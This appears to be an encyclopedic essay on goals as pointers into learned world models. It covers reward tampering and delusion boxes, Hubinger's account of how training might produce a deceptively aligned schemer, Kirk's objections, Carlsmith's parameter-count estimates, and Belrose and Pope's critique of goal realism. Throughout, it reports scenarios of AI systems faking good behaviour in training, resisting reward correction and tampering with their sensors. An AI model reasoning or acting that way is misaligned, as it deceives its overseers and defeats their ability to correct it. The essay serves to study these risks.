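# Goals as pointers into a learned world model

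## World models and three kinds of objective

A goal pointer is whatever in an agent makes one of its learned concepts its goal. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. A neural network learns many concepts during training, such as diamonds, gold coins, or the approval of whoever grades its output. If the network also develops goals, a goal about diamonds could refer to the diamond concept the network already uses to predict what happens next, rather than contain a second description of diamonds. An agent with this kind of goal would behave differently from one that pursues a reward signal or a pleasing camera image, especially once it can interfere with the signal or the camera. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such goals and whether a trained network has goals in any deep sense.

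A world model is the part of an agent that represents how its surroundings are and how they respond to actions. For a chess program, the rules and the current position are enough. A household robot has to build a less exact model from camera images, which might represent that there is a kitchen behind this door and that a chair slides when pushed. Much of what such a model represents is inferred from observations and never observed directly, as when the robot infers from pixels that the floor under the sofa is dirty. Quantities inferred in this way are called latent variables. A concept is a latent variable, or a stable pattern of several, that stands for a kind of thing or a property, such as dirt. A world model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. One robot's ontology might contain rooms, furniture and dirt, while another's contains only a grid of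 squares with a brightness for each. To state a goal about clean rooms in the second robot's ontology, someone would first have to work out which patterns of brightness correspond to a clean room.

### One robot, three objectives

An agent with a world model can predict the result of each available action. The action it chooses depends on the quantity it maximises.

That quantity could be a reward signal, a number that reaches the agent from outside, from a program or from a person with a button. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, usually describes an agent as maximising the sum of these numbers. Alternatively, the agent could score its own observations: a function $f(O)$ takes the camera image $O$ and returns 1 if the image shows a clean room and 0 if it does not. Or the agent could score the state of the world as its model represents it.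 A function $U(Z)$ then takes latent variables $Z$, such as whether the room is clean. Since the agent never observes $Z$, it maximises an expectation under its own model,

$$E[U(Z)\mid a]=\sum_z P(z\mid a)\,U(z),$$

where $P(z\mid a)$ is the probability that the model gives to state $z$ if the agent takes action $a$.

A cleaning robot might have two options. If it cleans, the room will be clean and look clean to its camera with probability 0.95. If it tapes a photo of a clean room over the camera, the image will look clean with probability 1, but the room will be clean with probability 0.

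| What the robot maximises | Clean the room | Tape up the photo |
|---|---|---|
| $f(O)$: the image looks clean | 0.95 | 1 |
| $U(Z)$: the room is clean | 0.95 | 0 |

A robot that maximises $f(O)$ tapes up the photo, and would still do so if it got better at cleaning, unless it could clean perfectly. A robot that maximises $E[U(Z)]$ cleans. The two robots share one world model and agree on every number in the table, and neither has a false belief. A reward-maximising robot's behaviour depends on who or what gives the reward. If a program reads the camera and gives a reward of 1 for a clean image, the robot tapes up the photo. If the owner walks through the room and then presses a button to give the reward, the robot cleans, at least until it finds a way to press the button itself.

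Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the contrast as a pair of formulas. A reward agent maximises $\sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$, while a utility agent maximises $\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$, where $B$ is the agent's beliefs, $s$ is the state of the world and $r$ is the reward. The second formula doesn't include the reward, so the utility agent gains nothing by seizing it. They compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user pleasant delusions and cuts them off from real life. The reward agent would choose to enter the machine, but the utility agent would not.

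### The delusion box

The taped photo is an example of what Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, calls a "delusion box". The paper splits an agent's environment in two: an inner environment that produces an observation, and a delusion box that can change the observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box. Their agents are modeled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to reason about what an agent would do at the limit of intelligence. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its own reward channel.

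The reward-maximising agent programs the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Suppose it assigns probability $p$ to the claim that such a box exists, and earns $\bar r$ per step by honest means. Using the box is then worth at least $p$ per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, so the agent switches by the time $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an agent with an honest average of 0.95, this threshold is a little over 95 per cent, and the agent can reach that confidence by exploring.

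Replacing the reward with a goal does not stop the agent from using the box, because Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of observations. The value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If two steps of fake observations would satisfy the goal and honest work would take ten, the agent uses the box once it assigns the box's existence a probability above $2^{2-10}$, or 1 in 256. An agent that scores points for correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence it can predict. An agent that maximises its knowledge of the environment is the exception, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally and give few full proofs.

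Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that people do not judge their lives by their sensory input. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight and quiet, and Hibbard concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. That is a verdict on a mental model, which observations helped to build. Hibbard proposed to define an agent's utility in the same two steps. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes

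$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where $z$ runs over the hidden states of the model. This is the objective $E[U(Z)]$ for an agent that has to learn its model.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, an agent can directly observe a switch that takes a random setting every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's present setting. It can either watch the switch or turn on a simple delusion box, which overwrites its own observation. If it watches, it gets three steps in four right and guesses the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It leaves the box off because keeping it on would mean guessing every time and averaging 0.5. If the score had depended on matching the observation instead, the agent would have fed itself matching observations and scored 1 at every step. In the other example, the agent also leaves the box off,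 though it never observes the variable its score depends on and has to infer it from two others.

Hibbard's explanation is that the agent needs sharp estimates of the variable its score depends on, and the box blurs them. This reason lapses, as Hibbard concedes, in a deterministic world that the agent has already learned, where looking away costs nothing. Even there, though, the box offers no gain. For any action $a$,

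$$\sum_o P(o\mid h,a)\sum_z P(z\mid h,a,o)\,U(z)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,a)\,U(z).$$

The left side is the agent's expected estimate after its next observation $o$, and the right side is its current estimate. The agent therefore can't raise its expected estimate by choosing what to observe. The robot that tapes up a photo is certain to see a clean image, but it remembers taping up the photo, so it still assigns zero probability to the room being clean.

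Suppose the robot could erase that memory too. Its later self would look at the photo and believe the room was clean. The robot would still score this plan at 0, because it judges plans with the model it has when it chooses, and that model includes the tape, the erased memory and the dirty floor. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives a human example. Hibbard does not become a methamphetamine addict, because his present world model predicts that addiction would change his later motives and damage the health and family that matter to him now. This reasoning assumes a decent model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will come to harm whatever their goals.

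A designer who defines the objective in terms of a learned model has to do so before the model exists. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, perhaps a text description or a set of images, that the agent later matches to some structure in what it has learned. For example, the objective "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" requires the agent to find both John Smith and health among its own variables. Because the match may fail, Hibbard limits the proposal to environments about which designers can make sound assumptions in advance. He leaves open how the matching would work, which is one side of what researchers now call the pointers problem.

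### Reward tampering

An objective over latent variables protects against self-deception only when it refers to the right ones, because a world model can also represent the camera, the reward program and the wire between them. Everitt and Hutter split the state of the world into an inner part, such as the position on the board, and a part that describes what the agent has done to its sensors. If utility depends on the inner part alone, the sensor part drops out of the sum and the agent has no reason to deceive itself. But they also construct a utility function over states that gives each state the reward the sensors would report there, and an agent with that function tampers as readily as any reward-maximiser. In the robot's case, $Z$ could be the number that the reward program holds in memory, which the robot never sees and has to infer. If the program reads the camera, the robot would pursue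 $Z$ by taping up the photo.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the inputs to a reward function, which is the delusion box problem, from tampering with the reward function itself. In the paper's grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the reward function, and other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reward-maximiser makes the rewards for both rocks and diamonds positive and collects everything.

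The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, resembles Hibbard's. The agent judges future states by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from a more generous function later. But an agent that foresees how a corrected function would redirect its later actions avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Hibbard had proved something close to this, that under a few assumptions an agent never chooses to rewrite its own utility function, and he considered it a good result. The same property that keeps an agent from deceiving itself can also make it resist correction. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem with an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later choices. That agent has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds. The result depends on certain conditions, such as the reward function affecting the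 world only through the agent's actions.

Everitt and colleagues keep the core of Hibbard's proposal. Hibbard had shown that it worked only in specific cases. They find that computing rewards from the agent's beliefs removes the reason to tamper with inputs, provided that the reward function decodes those beliefs correctly. One model might encode 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would then reward the opposite behaviour.

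They also point out that an agent's beliefs contain no more information than its history of actions and observations. So a function of the full history can express any task that a designer can express by scoring beliefs. A rule with access to the robot's actions could give no reward after any history that includes the tape. The sharp contrast in the robot example holds for rules that score the image alone.

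### From designed agents to trained networks

In all of this work a designer writes the objective down, which nobody does for a neural network. Training scores the network's outputs, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's numerical weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The training objective is what this process scores. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will feign good behaviour during training, stresses that training this way leaves open which internal objectives, if any, the network ends up with. It might pursue the reward. The thesis discussed here is that it might instead use a goal pointer to pursue something that its own world model represents.

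The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger holds that goals will nearly always take this form. In a comment that Carlsmith prints, Hubinger describes goals as close to concepts, "pointers to things in the world model", and regards a direct representation of the goal as unrealistic. Carlsmith is unsure whether it means anything to value gold coins directly rather than through one's concept of them. The doubt is fair, but the distinction has some content. A network could in principle store one description of gold coins for prediction and a separate one for choosing actions. If it then learned more about coins, the separate description would stay the same, whereas a pointer would lead to the improved concept.

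The thesis also assumes that a network can have a goal. Goal realism is the view that a network can have an inner goal that causes, and so explains, its behaviour. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of a network's goal only summarises patterns in its behaviour. On this view, the network has learned heuristics that different contexts trigger, and observers may or may not find it useful to describe them as the pursuit of a goal. Both terms come from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), which defends reductionism.

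Carlsmith draws a related contrast about mechanism in the part of the report titled "Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has a "goal slot" separate from an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. The engine includes the world model and the ability to plan, and if the slot's contents change, the whole engine pursues the new goal. In a messy system, behaviour that looks goal-directed emerges from a mix of local heuristics and impulses, and goals aren't clearly separated from beliefs or skills. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle, since people can plan their way through an unfamiliar task but also reach for a cookie without having decided to. Varied environments favour explicit planning, while the need for speed within a narrow range favours heuristics, such as the instincts of a bond trader, which would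 fail in cryptocurrency.

A goal pointer is easiest to picture in the clean case, where a single link runs from the slot to a concept. In a messy network, many separate heuristics might each draw on the diamond concept, and the goal would have no single location. Gradient descent could then hardly replace one goal with another through a small change to the weights. The mess may also affect performance. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm. One loves animals but needs the wages for charity, and the other enjoys the work for its own sake. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, despite trying hard, because compassion interferes.

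These distinctions matter most for scheming, which is performing well in training in order to gain power later for a different goal. Scheming requires explicit planning, so it may require somewhat cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary good performance does. It also requires a goal that extends far enough into the future. Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to do well. Suppose that no AI system could seize power for at least six months, and that a model cares only about reward within an episode shorter than that. The model would have no reason to help prepare a takeover, and it would even report other systems that were plotting one if reporting were rewarded within the episode.

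A schemer therefore needs a goal that outlasts the episode, such as collecting gold coins over all time. The agent cannot tell from observations and rewards within the episode whether it will achieve such a goal, so it has to rely on what its world model represents about the future. The goal could even be reward, if the agent pursues it over all time. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a goal outlasts the episode. Carlsmith describes a model that cares about the reward for a single unit of behaviour, but wants the number stored for it in a database never to be edited. That model would have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely.

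## The gold-coin agent: how training could make a goal point at a concept

Hubinger's account of how training might produce a goal pointer begins with an agent that doesn't have one. The agent is trained to collect gold coins in a video game. Early on, it has learned almost nothing about coins, but it picks up habits that happen to score well, such as heading for the right-hand side of the screen. An agent in one real experiment did this because the coin was always there. Hubinger's agent may also develop a crude coin detector, circuitry that responds to, say, small yellow discs and steers the agent towards them. Such habits and detectors are proxies, things that correlated with the training objective during training and that the agent pursues in its place.

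In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a transcribed talk, Hubinger (2022) follows this agent through the rest of its training. The talk assumes that if pursuing a proxy could fail to lead the agent to the coins, the trainers add levels where it does fail, for instance by moving the coin to the left. In the limit of this adversarial training, only an agent that fully understands what the trainers want can score well. But agents with different goals could all have this understanding and score perfectly, so the assumption doesn't determine which goal the agent pursues.

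### From detector to pointer

Proxies come first because gradient descent adjusts each weight to improve the score given the other weights as they stand, so a component that helps only in combination with others tends to develop after them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this to goals. An agent that pursues a proxy needs to know only how its actions affect the proxy, while an agent that pursues the training objective itself also needs to know how the proxy bears on the objective. Proxies save computation too. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation.

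The detector and the world model both improve during training, but Hubinger expects the world model to improve faster. In a hard environment, finding something that correlates with the objective is much easier than learning enough about the world to achieve it, so most of the early gains come from better world-modelling. Improving the detector also has diminishing returns, since fixing the last error barely raises the score once the detector is right 99 times in 100. And an agent that explores has an incentive to learn about its surroundings, while only gradient descent can improve the detector.

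As evidence, Hubinger notes that developers use far more computation for pre-training language models, which mostly teaches them about the world, than for fine-tuning them for a purpose. A listener objected that this might only show that objectives take little computation to learn. Hubinger answered that this is because the model already understands the world by then, but conceded that the comparison doesn't establish whether an agent would perfect its proxies early or late.

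If Hubinger is right, the agent now knows more about coins than its behaviour reflects, which the talk calls an overhang. Its world model represents gold coins well enough to plan routes to them and to tell them from yellow buttons. But the detector that steers the agent still responds to the buttons, so the agent loses points in every level that has them. Gradient descent can recover those points by connecting the world model's concept of a coin to the part of the network that selects actions. When a listener asked whether this change could happen in small steps, Hubinger described a new circuit that develops beside the detector, gets better scores, and gradually takes over until the detector has no influence.

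Robert Kirk, commenting on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, doubted that the gap would open. The story treats the detector and the world model as separate mechanisms. Kirk expects the early proxies to use the world model's own concepts from the start, and expects the coin concept to improve largely because the agent is already using it as a target. Gradient descent would then have no unused knowledge to exploit, and the goal would shift smoothly as the concepts improved. This is an objection to Hubinger's sequence of events, but it is compatible with the idea that goals are pointers. If Kirk is right, the agent's goal was a pointer from the start, though at first to a poor concept.

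The account leaves some doubt about whether the new circuit points at gold coins or at whatever the training process scores. Hubinger's examples shift between the two, and both pointers lead to the same behaviour as long as the trainers reward gold coins. If the trainers switch to rewarding silver, an agent whose goal points at gold coins keeps collecting gold until gradient descent changes it, while an agent whose goal points at "what this training rewards" switches to silver as soon as it learns of the change.

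Most of the talk is about the second kind of pointer, which an agent can have only if it knows it is in training. In 2022 Hubinger thought language models lacked this situational awareness, but predicted that systems that act in the world would acquire it. According to a later comment on the talk, research on evaluation awareness, in which models recognise that they are being tested, seems to support this prediction.

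### Jesus, Luther and Pascal

Hubinger and colleagues had already described three ways a network could come to score perfectly on a complicated objective. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the network's own goal until it matches the training objective, so that the network has internalised it. In the other two, the network learns about the objective as a fact about the world. Gradient descent could then make the network's goal "point to" that information, which the paper calls corrigible alignment. Or the network could keep some other goal and pursue the training objective only as a means to it. This is scheming, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

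In the talk, Hubinger explains the three with an analogy he credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Suppose the Christian God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, and he would act that way without a book. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal has interests of his own, perhaps mathematics, but he doesn't want to go to hell, so he studies the Bible just as closely and obeys it to the letter. God cannot tell them apart by watching what they do, but they differ in what happens when they discover they had misread the text.

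| Model | What its goal contains | What it does on learning that the trainers meant something else |
|---|---|---|
| Internalised (Jesus) | The training objective, written out in full | Keeps the goal it has |
| Pointing (Luther) | A reference to a source, such as what the trainers want | Follows the source, even if it is the wrong source |
| Scheming (Pascal) | Some other long-term goal | Does what the trainers meant, for as long as that pays |

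A listener asked whether Luther would turn into Jesus after enough study, and Hubinger thinks he would not. If Luther rewrote his values to match his present reading of the Bible and then found a mistake in that reading, he would be stuck with the mistake, so by his own standards he does better to keep the pointer. The two models can therefore know the same things and take the same actions throughout training and still differ internally.

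Pascal's reasoning depends on looking beyond the current run, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, gradient descent will change its goal, and it will go to A in every later run. A robot that heads straight for B therefore reaches it only once, while one that goes to A in both training runs can reach B in the remaining three.

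The paper lists three conditions for behaviour of this kind. The network's goal has to extend beyond the next change to its weights. Its world model has to include the fact that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. And it has to predict that the threat of modification will eventually go away.

The talk describes how the gold-coin agent could reach each outcome. To internalise the objective, the agent would need a perfect detector before it learned that it was in training. It would then have nothing to gain from scheming, so it would stay as it was. Hubinger considers this order very unlikely for a complicated objective, because gradient descent would have to keep improving the detector long after the gains had become tiny. It is more plausible for a simple objective, such as Hubinger's example of predicting the next word of a text.

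The remaining two cases, Luther and Pascal, both start from the overhang. For a Luther, gradient descent replaces the detector with a pointer. For a Pascal, it keeps the crude goal but extends it in time, so that the agent wants gold coins (or whatever its detector responds to) forever. If this agent understands its training, it will work out that it should do whatever scores well now and collect its coins later. Its goal then no longer affects its score, because it would behave the same way in training if it wanted stamps or paperclips. Gradient descent therefore puts almost no pressure on the goal to change, and the goal "crystallises".

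### The duckling's mistake

Hubinger thinks the pointing route is longer than it looks, and uses the example of a duckling to explain why. A duckling has to follow its mother but hatches without a description of her, so it follows the first thing it sees. This rule is short and usually works, and it uses the duckling's own perception to fill in the details. But if the duckling sees a person first, it will follow the person.

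More knowledge doesn't fix this. The duckling may come to understand ducks and know exactly which one laid its egg, but it will still follow the person, because the rule was never about mothers. Its learning improves its picture of the person. Hubinger makes the same point about a Luther who mistakes a forgery for the Bible and puts all his scholarship into obeying the forgery. A pointer passes on any improvement in the concept it points at, but learning won't move it to a different concept.

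Hubinger imagines that a trained network's goal could point to whatever a particular computer stores, whatever the human in a particular chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. Each of these pointers could match the trainers' wishes in most situations. The network loses some points when its pointer doesn't match those wishes, and gradient descent has to make the corrections one at a time, with a smaller gain each time.

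A listener suggested that the reward signal might be easy to point at. Hubinger replied that "the reward signal" could mean the mathematical value of the reward function or the state of some transistors, and that either is awkward to specify in terms of the agent's environment. The agent's ontology is more likely to already include people. The trainers could also separate the candidate goals by building levels where they change the stored number but not the human's instructions. An agent that pursued the number, like the cleaning robot that values what the reward program holds in memory, would score badly on those levels.

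A schemer avoids the duckling's mistake. When it learns that the trainers care about the real mother, it follows the real mother at once, because its own plans depend on giving the trainers what they want. Its behaviour in training therefore always uses everything it knows about the objective. Hubinger concludes that gradient descent reaches a high score sooner by making the crude goal long-term than by finding the right pointer. In a comment under the talk, he gave a probability of about 90 per cent that reinforcement learning in complex environments, scaled up without limit, would eventually produce a schemer, but asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

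### Which change is easier?

The conclusion depends on comparing two changes to a network, and nobody has measured either. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes making the goal long-term as a short and simple change, but Kirk questions this in a comment. An agent can't pursue coins for ever unless its world model and planning already extend that far ahead, and an agent trained on short games may not have needed them to. Some proxies also depend on timing. For example, wrapping up a task to present it to a human makes sense near the end of an episode, but it is unclear what it would mean to pursue that for ever.

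Kirk also argues that training can produce the pointer more easily than Hubinger allows. By this stage the agent is supposed to understand the training process, including its objective. If one concept in the world model stands for that objective, redirecting the goal to that concept and extending the old goal into the future seem "equally easy". Redirecting might even be easier, since an agent whose goal points at the concept needs less foresight than a scheming one and could arise earlier in training.

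Hubinger was less certain in a post published three days after the transcript. *Sticky goals* (2022) calls it "quite unclear" which change gradient descent would make, but gives a reason to expect scheming in the long run. Making a goal long-term takes about the same effort whatever the training objective is, while building a pointer takes more effort the more complex the objective is. For a complicated enough objective, gradient descent should therefore favor scheming.

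Kirk answered in a comment on the post that a schemer also needs a pointer to the training objective, or it wouldn't know what to imitate. Hubinger replied that a pointing model must have the pointer hard-coded in its weights, which training fixes, while a schemer can build one at run time in its activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. To build it, the schemer can use the planning ability and knowledge of the world that every capable model needs anyway.

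Kirk had two responses. First, working out the trainers' wishes again at every decision takes a lot of computation, so a scheming network might do better with dedicated circuitry for it, which would be stored in the weights. Second, a pointing model could use any procedure that a schemer uses to work out what the trainers want. Its goal would be "do what the training process rewards", and it would fill in the details at run time just as the schemer does. Kirk expected such a goal to be about as simple as the schemer's arbitrary goal.

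After a conversation, Kirk came to agree with Hubinger, though about a narrower case than the one they had started with, in which training selects only for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter. The weights might then hold a very simple world model, perhaps little more than physics, and the network would derive everything else as it runs. The only very simple goal known to produce good training behaviour would be an arbitrary long-term one, combined with the discovery that scheming serves it. Any goal that reliably aimed at the training objective would have to specify that objective explicitly.

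The concession doesn't apply to the gold-coin agent, because its weights already contain a good concept of what the trainers want, which is where the overhang came from. A network that stores only physics has no such concept for a goal to point at. When a network does store the concept, Kirk's second response still looks sound, and the only answer to it in the talk is the duckling's difficulty in picking out the right concept.

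*Sticky goals* also proposes an experiment on how readily gradient descent replaces a goal. Researchers would first train an agent to build houses out of diamonds in one area of Minecraft. They would then alternate between two stages. In the first, the agent gets rewards for collecting diamonds but can't enter the building area. In the second, it gets no rewards and can do as it likes. If it goes back to building houses, it kept its old goal and learned to collect diamonds as a means to it. If it doesn't, gradient descent probably gave it a new goal of collecting diamonds.

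One commenter was willing to bet at ten to one that the agent would mostly not build houses. The commenter thought such an agent would be too poor at means-end reasoning for the old goal to be of any use, so a negative result would be weak evidence about more capable systems. Another commenter asked for separate evidence that anything carries over from the first round of training, since otherwise researchers couldn't tell a replaced goal from general forgetting.

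### What a pointer costs

The other half of Hubinger's case for scheming ignores the order of events. It assumes that training always ends up with much the same solution, the simplest one that scores well. Hubinger pictures a network as three parts, a world model, a procedure for planning, and a goal, so that

$$\text{complexity}\approx C(\text{world model})+C(\text{planning})+C(\text{goal}).$$

All three kinds of model need the same world model and the same planning ability, so they differ only in what it takes to specify the goal. An internalised goal has to spell out the whole training objective. A pointing goal has to specify a source that always leads to the right place. A schemer's goal can be anything long-term, so training can settle on the simplest. There is only one possible internalised model (Jesus), but there are several pointing models (Luthers), since more than one copy of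 the Bible would do, and endless schemers (Pascals). This argument improves on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which Hubinger and colleagues gave pointing models and schemers the same advantage over internalised ones, because both can look up parts of the objective in their environment instead of storing them.

In *Simplicity arguments*, part of the report on scheming, Carlsmith tries to quantify the saving. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to reproduce what the network does. Because that length depends on the programming language, Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters (weights) the network uses. A network has a limited number of parameters during training, so if it uses fewer for one task, it can use the rest to score better at another.

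Carlsmith starts with the cost of storing a concept such as honesty. Large language models with around a trillion parameters seem to represent a great many concepts of this kind. Suppose that a model devotes at most 1 per cent of its parameters to them and knows at least 10,000, which is cautious when an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. Then the average concept costs at most

$$\frac{0.01\times 10^{12}}{10^{4}}=10^{6}$$

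parameters. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model.

Even this overstates how much simpler the schemer is, because it also needs the concept of honesty to represent what the trainers are looking for. Every model on the list already has the concept in its world model. The relevant comparison is therefore the extra machinery needed to turn that concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of things that are imperfect and impermanent. *Wabi-sabi* is probably harder to learn, but for someone who has learned both, it isn't obvious that pursuing it takes more machinery than pursuing pleasure. If the goal amounts to "go for that", the instruction is the same length whichever concept "that" refers to.

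A pointer does have to pick out one concept among many. Suppose, generously, that the world model contains $2^{50}$ concepts, about a thousand for every parameter in the network. A string of 50 binary digits is enough to give each one a different label, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing at an average concept rather than the cheapest possible one costs at most 50 extra parameters. As a share of the model this is

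$$\frac{50}{10^{12}}=\frac{1}{2\times 10^{10}},$$

or one twenty-billionth. The exact number of concepts hardly matters, since doubling it adds one bit. With 10,000 concepts, a label would take 14 bits.

This calculation weakens simplicity arguments for scheming but doesn't eliminate them. Carlsmith imagines the concepts stored at numbered locations in a database. The trainers' objective might be at location 12,634 and reward at 35,364, while some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred. In binary, these addresses take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits, respectively, so pointing to the scheming goal takes at least 7 fewer bits than pointing to the trainers' objective and at least 9 fewer than pointing to reward.

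Whether savings of this size matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so because spare parameters can be used to raise the score, saving seven or fifty parameters out of a trillion will make no noticeable difference. Hubinger has in mind something closer to a prior in which each extra bit halves a network's probability. Saving 7 bits would then make the schemer 128 times as likely, and saving 50 bits would make it about $10^{15}$ times as likely. Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater". A deficit of ten bits would be manageable, perhaps by training several networks and combining them, while 10,000 bits might mean rebuilding the training process. Carlsmith's estimate falls towards the manageable end of that range. But Carlsmith doesn't assume that gradient descent selects networks with probabilities of this kind, and that question can't be settled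 by this calculation.

### Where the database is only a toy

Nobody has found a numbered list of concepts inside a network, and Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on this picture. It makes a pointer look like a short address in a dedicated slot. A messy network has no such slot, so turning a concept into a goal there could take many changes to the weights. Belrose and Pope argue that a separate slot would be inefficient. Some concepts may be easier to turn into goals than others, but there is no evident reason why these should be the ones that are easy to store. An argument that links ease of storage to ease of becoming a goal has to assume that the network stores concepts in a particular way.

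The limit of 50 bits also applies to an average. Carlsmith assumes that the simplest goal that scores well without scheming takes roughly the average number of bits to point at. But "what the trainers want" may not have its own entry. It may be a compound of several concepts with exceptions, in which case the pointer has to specify the whole combination. The duckling had this kind of trouble. The calculation also leaves out the training needed to find the pointer. A short address takes few bits to store, but gradient descent may still need a great many steps to find it.

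The strongest form of the simplicity argument also has an odd implication. Suppose that the simplest long-term goal in a detailed world model is to maximise hydrogen. If training selects hard for simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, then an agent trained only on gold coins should end up scheming to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical, and most stories about scheming do give the agent a goal with some link to its training, such as getting gold things for ever. A defender could say that concepts which come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, but that would also apply to the trainers' objective and reward, which come up more often than almost anything else.

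Strong selection for simplicity also fits badly with crystallised goals. A schemer plays along in training so that its goal will survive. If gradient descent keeps simplifying the goal, the original goal won't survive, and the agent has less reason to play along. Hubinger suggested in discussion that the agent might play along anyway, because there is some chance that it is already the kind of model that training favours. Carlsmith replies that an agent has no grounds for believing this if it can tell that its goal is not the simplest.

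Finally, the sum of three terms leaves out any extra machinery that scheming might need. A schemer has to reason about why a high score serves its plans and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith points out that this might take additional parameters. If the goal saves only 50 parameters, even a little extra machinery would cancel the saving. Hubinger thinks any good planner will arrive at this reasoning without extra weights, but will take longer to run. Pressure for speed would then count against schemers, which gives Hubinger some hope, but not much. In one set of language models trained to translate, those with just enough parameters to fit their training data did worst on new text. Hubinger takes this as a sign that developers who want capable systems will move away from speed and towards simplicity.

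## The hospital planner and the frog: objections to real inner goals

Any estimate of how many bits it takes to specify a network's goal assumes that the network has one. Belrose and Pope reject this assumption in replying to the counting argument for scheming, the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are endlessly many possible kinds. They give the parallel case of a network that learned addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits. Almost every function that fits those 992 sums gets the others wrong, yet the network learned to add. The number of possible outcomes is therefore a poor guide to which one training will produce.

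A defender could say that goals are different because they cause the behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that we may treat possibilities as equally likely only at the most fundamental level of explanation. If a network's goal occupied a slot and directed everything else, it might be fair to count goals even though it is unfair to count behaviours. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's principle, but they still want to rebut this defence, so they argue against goal realism using the examples of a hospital planner and a frog.

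### Picking the best of a thousand plans

In the hospital example, a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past malpractice suits estimates the odds that each plan will lead to a suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds. This system searches for whatever scores best on an objective it explicitly represents, which is how Hubinger and colleagues had described a system with an inner goal.

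Belrose and Pope deny that avoiding lawsuits is the system's goal. Its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to write, and they compare the classifier's score to a Bayesian update on that prior. The arithmetic supports the comparison. If a plan scores better than a fraction $u$ of everything the language model might write, picking the best of $N$ multiplies its probability by roughly

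$$N u^{N-1}.$$

With 1,000 proposals, a plan that beats 99.9 per cent of the others becomes about 368 times as likely, while one that beats only 99 per cent becomes about 23 times less likely. No plan becomes more than $N$ times as likely. So if the language model would write a plan to blackmail the hospital's directors once in a billion attempts, the system will pick that plan at most once in a million runs, however well it scores.

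The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of this factor over the plans the system picks:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For 1,000 proposals this is about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value if the language model hardly ever writes the same plan twice. But a model with two equally likely outputs can't shift by more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. Each doubling of $N$ adds about one bit to the bound, so even a million proposals allow no more than 18.5 bits.

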